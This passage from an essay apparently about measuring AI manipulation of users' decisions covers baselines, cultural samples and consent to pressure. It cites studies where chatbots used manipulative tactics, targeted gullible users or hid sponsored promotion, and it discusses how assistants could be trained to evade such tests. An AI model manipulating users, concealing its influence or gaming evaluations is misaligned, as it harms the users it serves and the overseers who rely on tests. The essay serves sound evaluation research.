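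Individual tactics were no more reliable as a guide to change. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were correlated with more. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for multiple comparisons, and the model that counted the tactics agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time on a set of borderline replies. As the researchers conclude, tactics and effects need to be measured separately.

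Ratings did not indicate propensity either. In the policy conversations, people rated the model with manipulative instructions 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, and the other model 4.25. In finance, they rated the model with manipulative instructions slightly higher (4.06 against 3.90).

The study also shows why a test about decisions has to measure what people do as well as what they believe. Manipulative conversations persuaded many more people than the cards to change sides on policy, but the share who then gave up part of their bonus for a related campaign rose only from 12.1% to 14.7%, a difference that chance could explain. In finance, the share who staked bonus money on the investment strategy they had chosen rose from 52% to 62%.

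### Whose decisions to measure

Participants in India differed from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons of beliefs and behaviour. These comparisons combine results from the cards and the conversations, so they do not show that the AI had more or less influence in India. But they are a good reason not to test only Americans and generalise to everyone else. A judge can account for cultural differences by imagining how the law's average consumer would react, but a tester has to recruit participants from the cultures in question.

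An average can also hide a large effect on a small group. If an assistant shifts the decisions of 2% of its users by 80 points and doesn't affect anyone else's, the average shift is only 1.6 points. Williams and colleagues produced this pattern in their simulation, where the model targeted gullible users. A tester should therefore calculate the shift separately for users about whom the assistant has different information, because the assistant can use that information to treat them differently.

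### No baseline is neutral

Every offer has a tone, a length and an order, so the baseline is arguably just another influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) raises this problem for recommender systems, the software that selects posts or videos. A researcher could compare a feed to random posts, chronological posts, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. The paper also points out that any interaction changes people, and says there is no obvious way to measure how much of the change was involuntary.

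A tester needs only a defensible baseline, and can use several. Suppose three careful people each write a plain insurance offer, and 17, 20 and 24 travellers in 100 accept them. The stories then raise acceptance by 33, 30 or 26 points, which is a lot by any of these baselines. The plain statistics raise it by 8, 5 or 1, which is too little to conclude much from. A sensible threshold would be at least as large as the spread between the fair offers, which is 7 points here, so the test can detect large shifts but not small ones.

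Keeping the content constant also helps. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) describes an experiment in which 120 people each completed twelve tasks with an AI. Some of the AI's answers were falsely presented as guidance from experts or officials, or used fear and time limits to pressure people. The control answers were similar in meaning but left out the manipulative framing. Keeping the content constant is harder with a story about a hospital bill, because removing the vivid details also removes some of the information.

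For questions with no plain offer to compare, another possible baseline is what people decide after good deliberation. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the results of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models. Most discussed one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals from earlier polls, and the rest talked about travel. Talking about the proposals tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, a pattern not seen among people who talked about travel.

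This is mildly reassuring about how ordinary models discuss politics. But unlike the polls, the conversations didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that a similar change of opinion doesn't show that the models and the polls changed people's minds in the same way.

There is no deliberative poll to serve as a baseline for a personal question, such as whether a particular woman should end a friendship. A plain answer may not work as a baseline either, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers about their conflicts as quiet agreement. The objection therefore still largely applies to personal advice of this kind.

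### Users who ask for pressure

A traveller might ask the assistant to frighten her into buying insurance. The assistant's stories would still change her decision, and safeguards might still reverse that change, so the test appears to classify something she requested as manipulation.

The tester can solve this by examining the request first, because she used it to decide how the assistant should influence her. If she made the request before hearing any stories and knew what she was asking for, she chose the later shift. If the assistant prompted the request, the tester can apply the same formula to it. Suppose 5 travellers in 100 ask for pressure without prompting, and 40 in 100 ask after the assistant remarks that most people need a push. The decision shift for the request is then 35 points, and the request needs the same scrutiny as the purchase.

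I think this reply works. It depends on what she agreed to beforehand, not on how she felt later, so it does not bring approval back into the test. It excuses only what she agreed to, so a request for frightening stories would not excuse hiding the price.

### Judging a single conversation

Even a perfect experiment cannot show whether the assistant manipulated a particular traveller, because the results don't show which buyers would also have accepted a neutral offer.

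Predicting each person's reaction from a transcript does not solve this. In the study by Shen and colleagues, language models predicted how far people's beliefs would move. The predictions were most accurate when the chatbot used personal information to steer people towards something harmful, with a correlation of 0.54 between the best model's predictions and the real changes. They were least accurate, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34, when a personalised chatbot steered people towards something good for them. Satisfied, well-served users are therefore hard to identify by this method too.

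So the objection is correct about individuals, and the test should not decide whether one customer gets compensation. But a developer deciding whether to keep the stories, or an authority deciding whether to prohibit them, needs to know how they affect customers in general, and a group experiment is well suited to measuring that.

The wording of a chatbot's messages changes from one conversation to the next, so the experiment has to test the system that writes them. A company could randomly give some users an assistant trained partly on thumbs-up ratings and others an assistant trained without them, then compare how many in each group buy insurance. The "influence" in the formula would then be the training method. The experiment would also provide the comparison missing from OpenAI's accounts of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

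### Training an assistant to pass the test

Companies that have to pass a test will train their assistants to pass it, whether or not they mean to cheat. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* mentions Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful when people optimise for it. For this reason, Hewitt and colleagues advise against using their benchmark as a training target.

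The company's simplest trick is to make its "neutral" baseline offer pushier. If 40 travellers in 100 then accept that offer, the measured shift from the stories falls from 30 points to 10, although the stories haven't changed. An outside body could prevent this by writing the baseline offers itself.

An assistant could also learn to avoid recognisable tactics. When Salvi and colleagues told chatbots to hide their attempts to promote books, readers became about half as good at identifying what the chatbot had promoted. The share who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, which was still about 14 points higher than when the chatbot had merely listed the sponsored books first. Concealment would have defeated a test that relied on people noticing tactics, but it did not hide the change in what they chose, which is a strong reason to count decisions.

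Influence that builds slowly is harder to detect. If an assistant spent a year earning a traveller's trust first, as Gorin's liar might, a one-afternoon experiment would not detect it. Longer experiments would help, but the company would have to keep some users on the comparison version for months.

The most worrying possibility is that training produces influence strong enough to survive the safeguards. If the stories created a fear that lasted through the pause and the statistics, purchases would stay at 50, and a careless tester would conclude that travellers had thought it over and still wanted the policy. Outsiders can vary the safeguards and keep their test conversations out of the training data, but neither precaution fully solves the problem. Testers can also ask travellers how often large hospital bills occur, since those with an exaggerated fear of the bills should still overestimate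 their frequency. However, an assistant would also pass this check if it had taught travellers the right odds but left them just as frightened.
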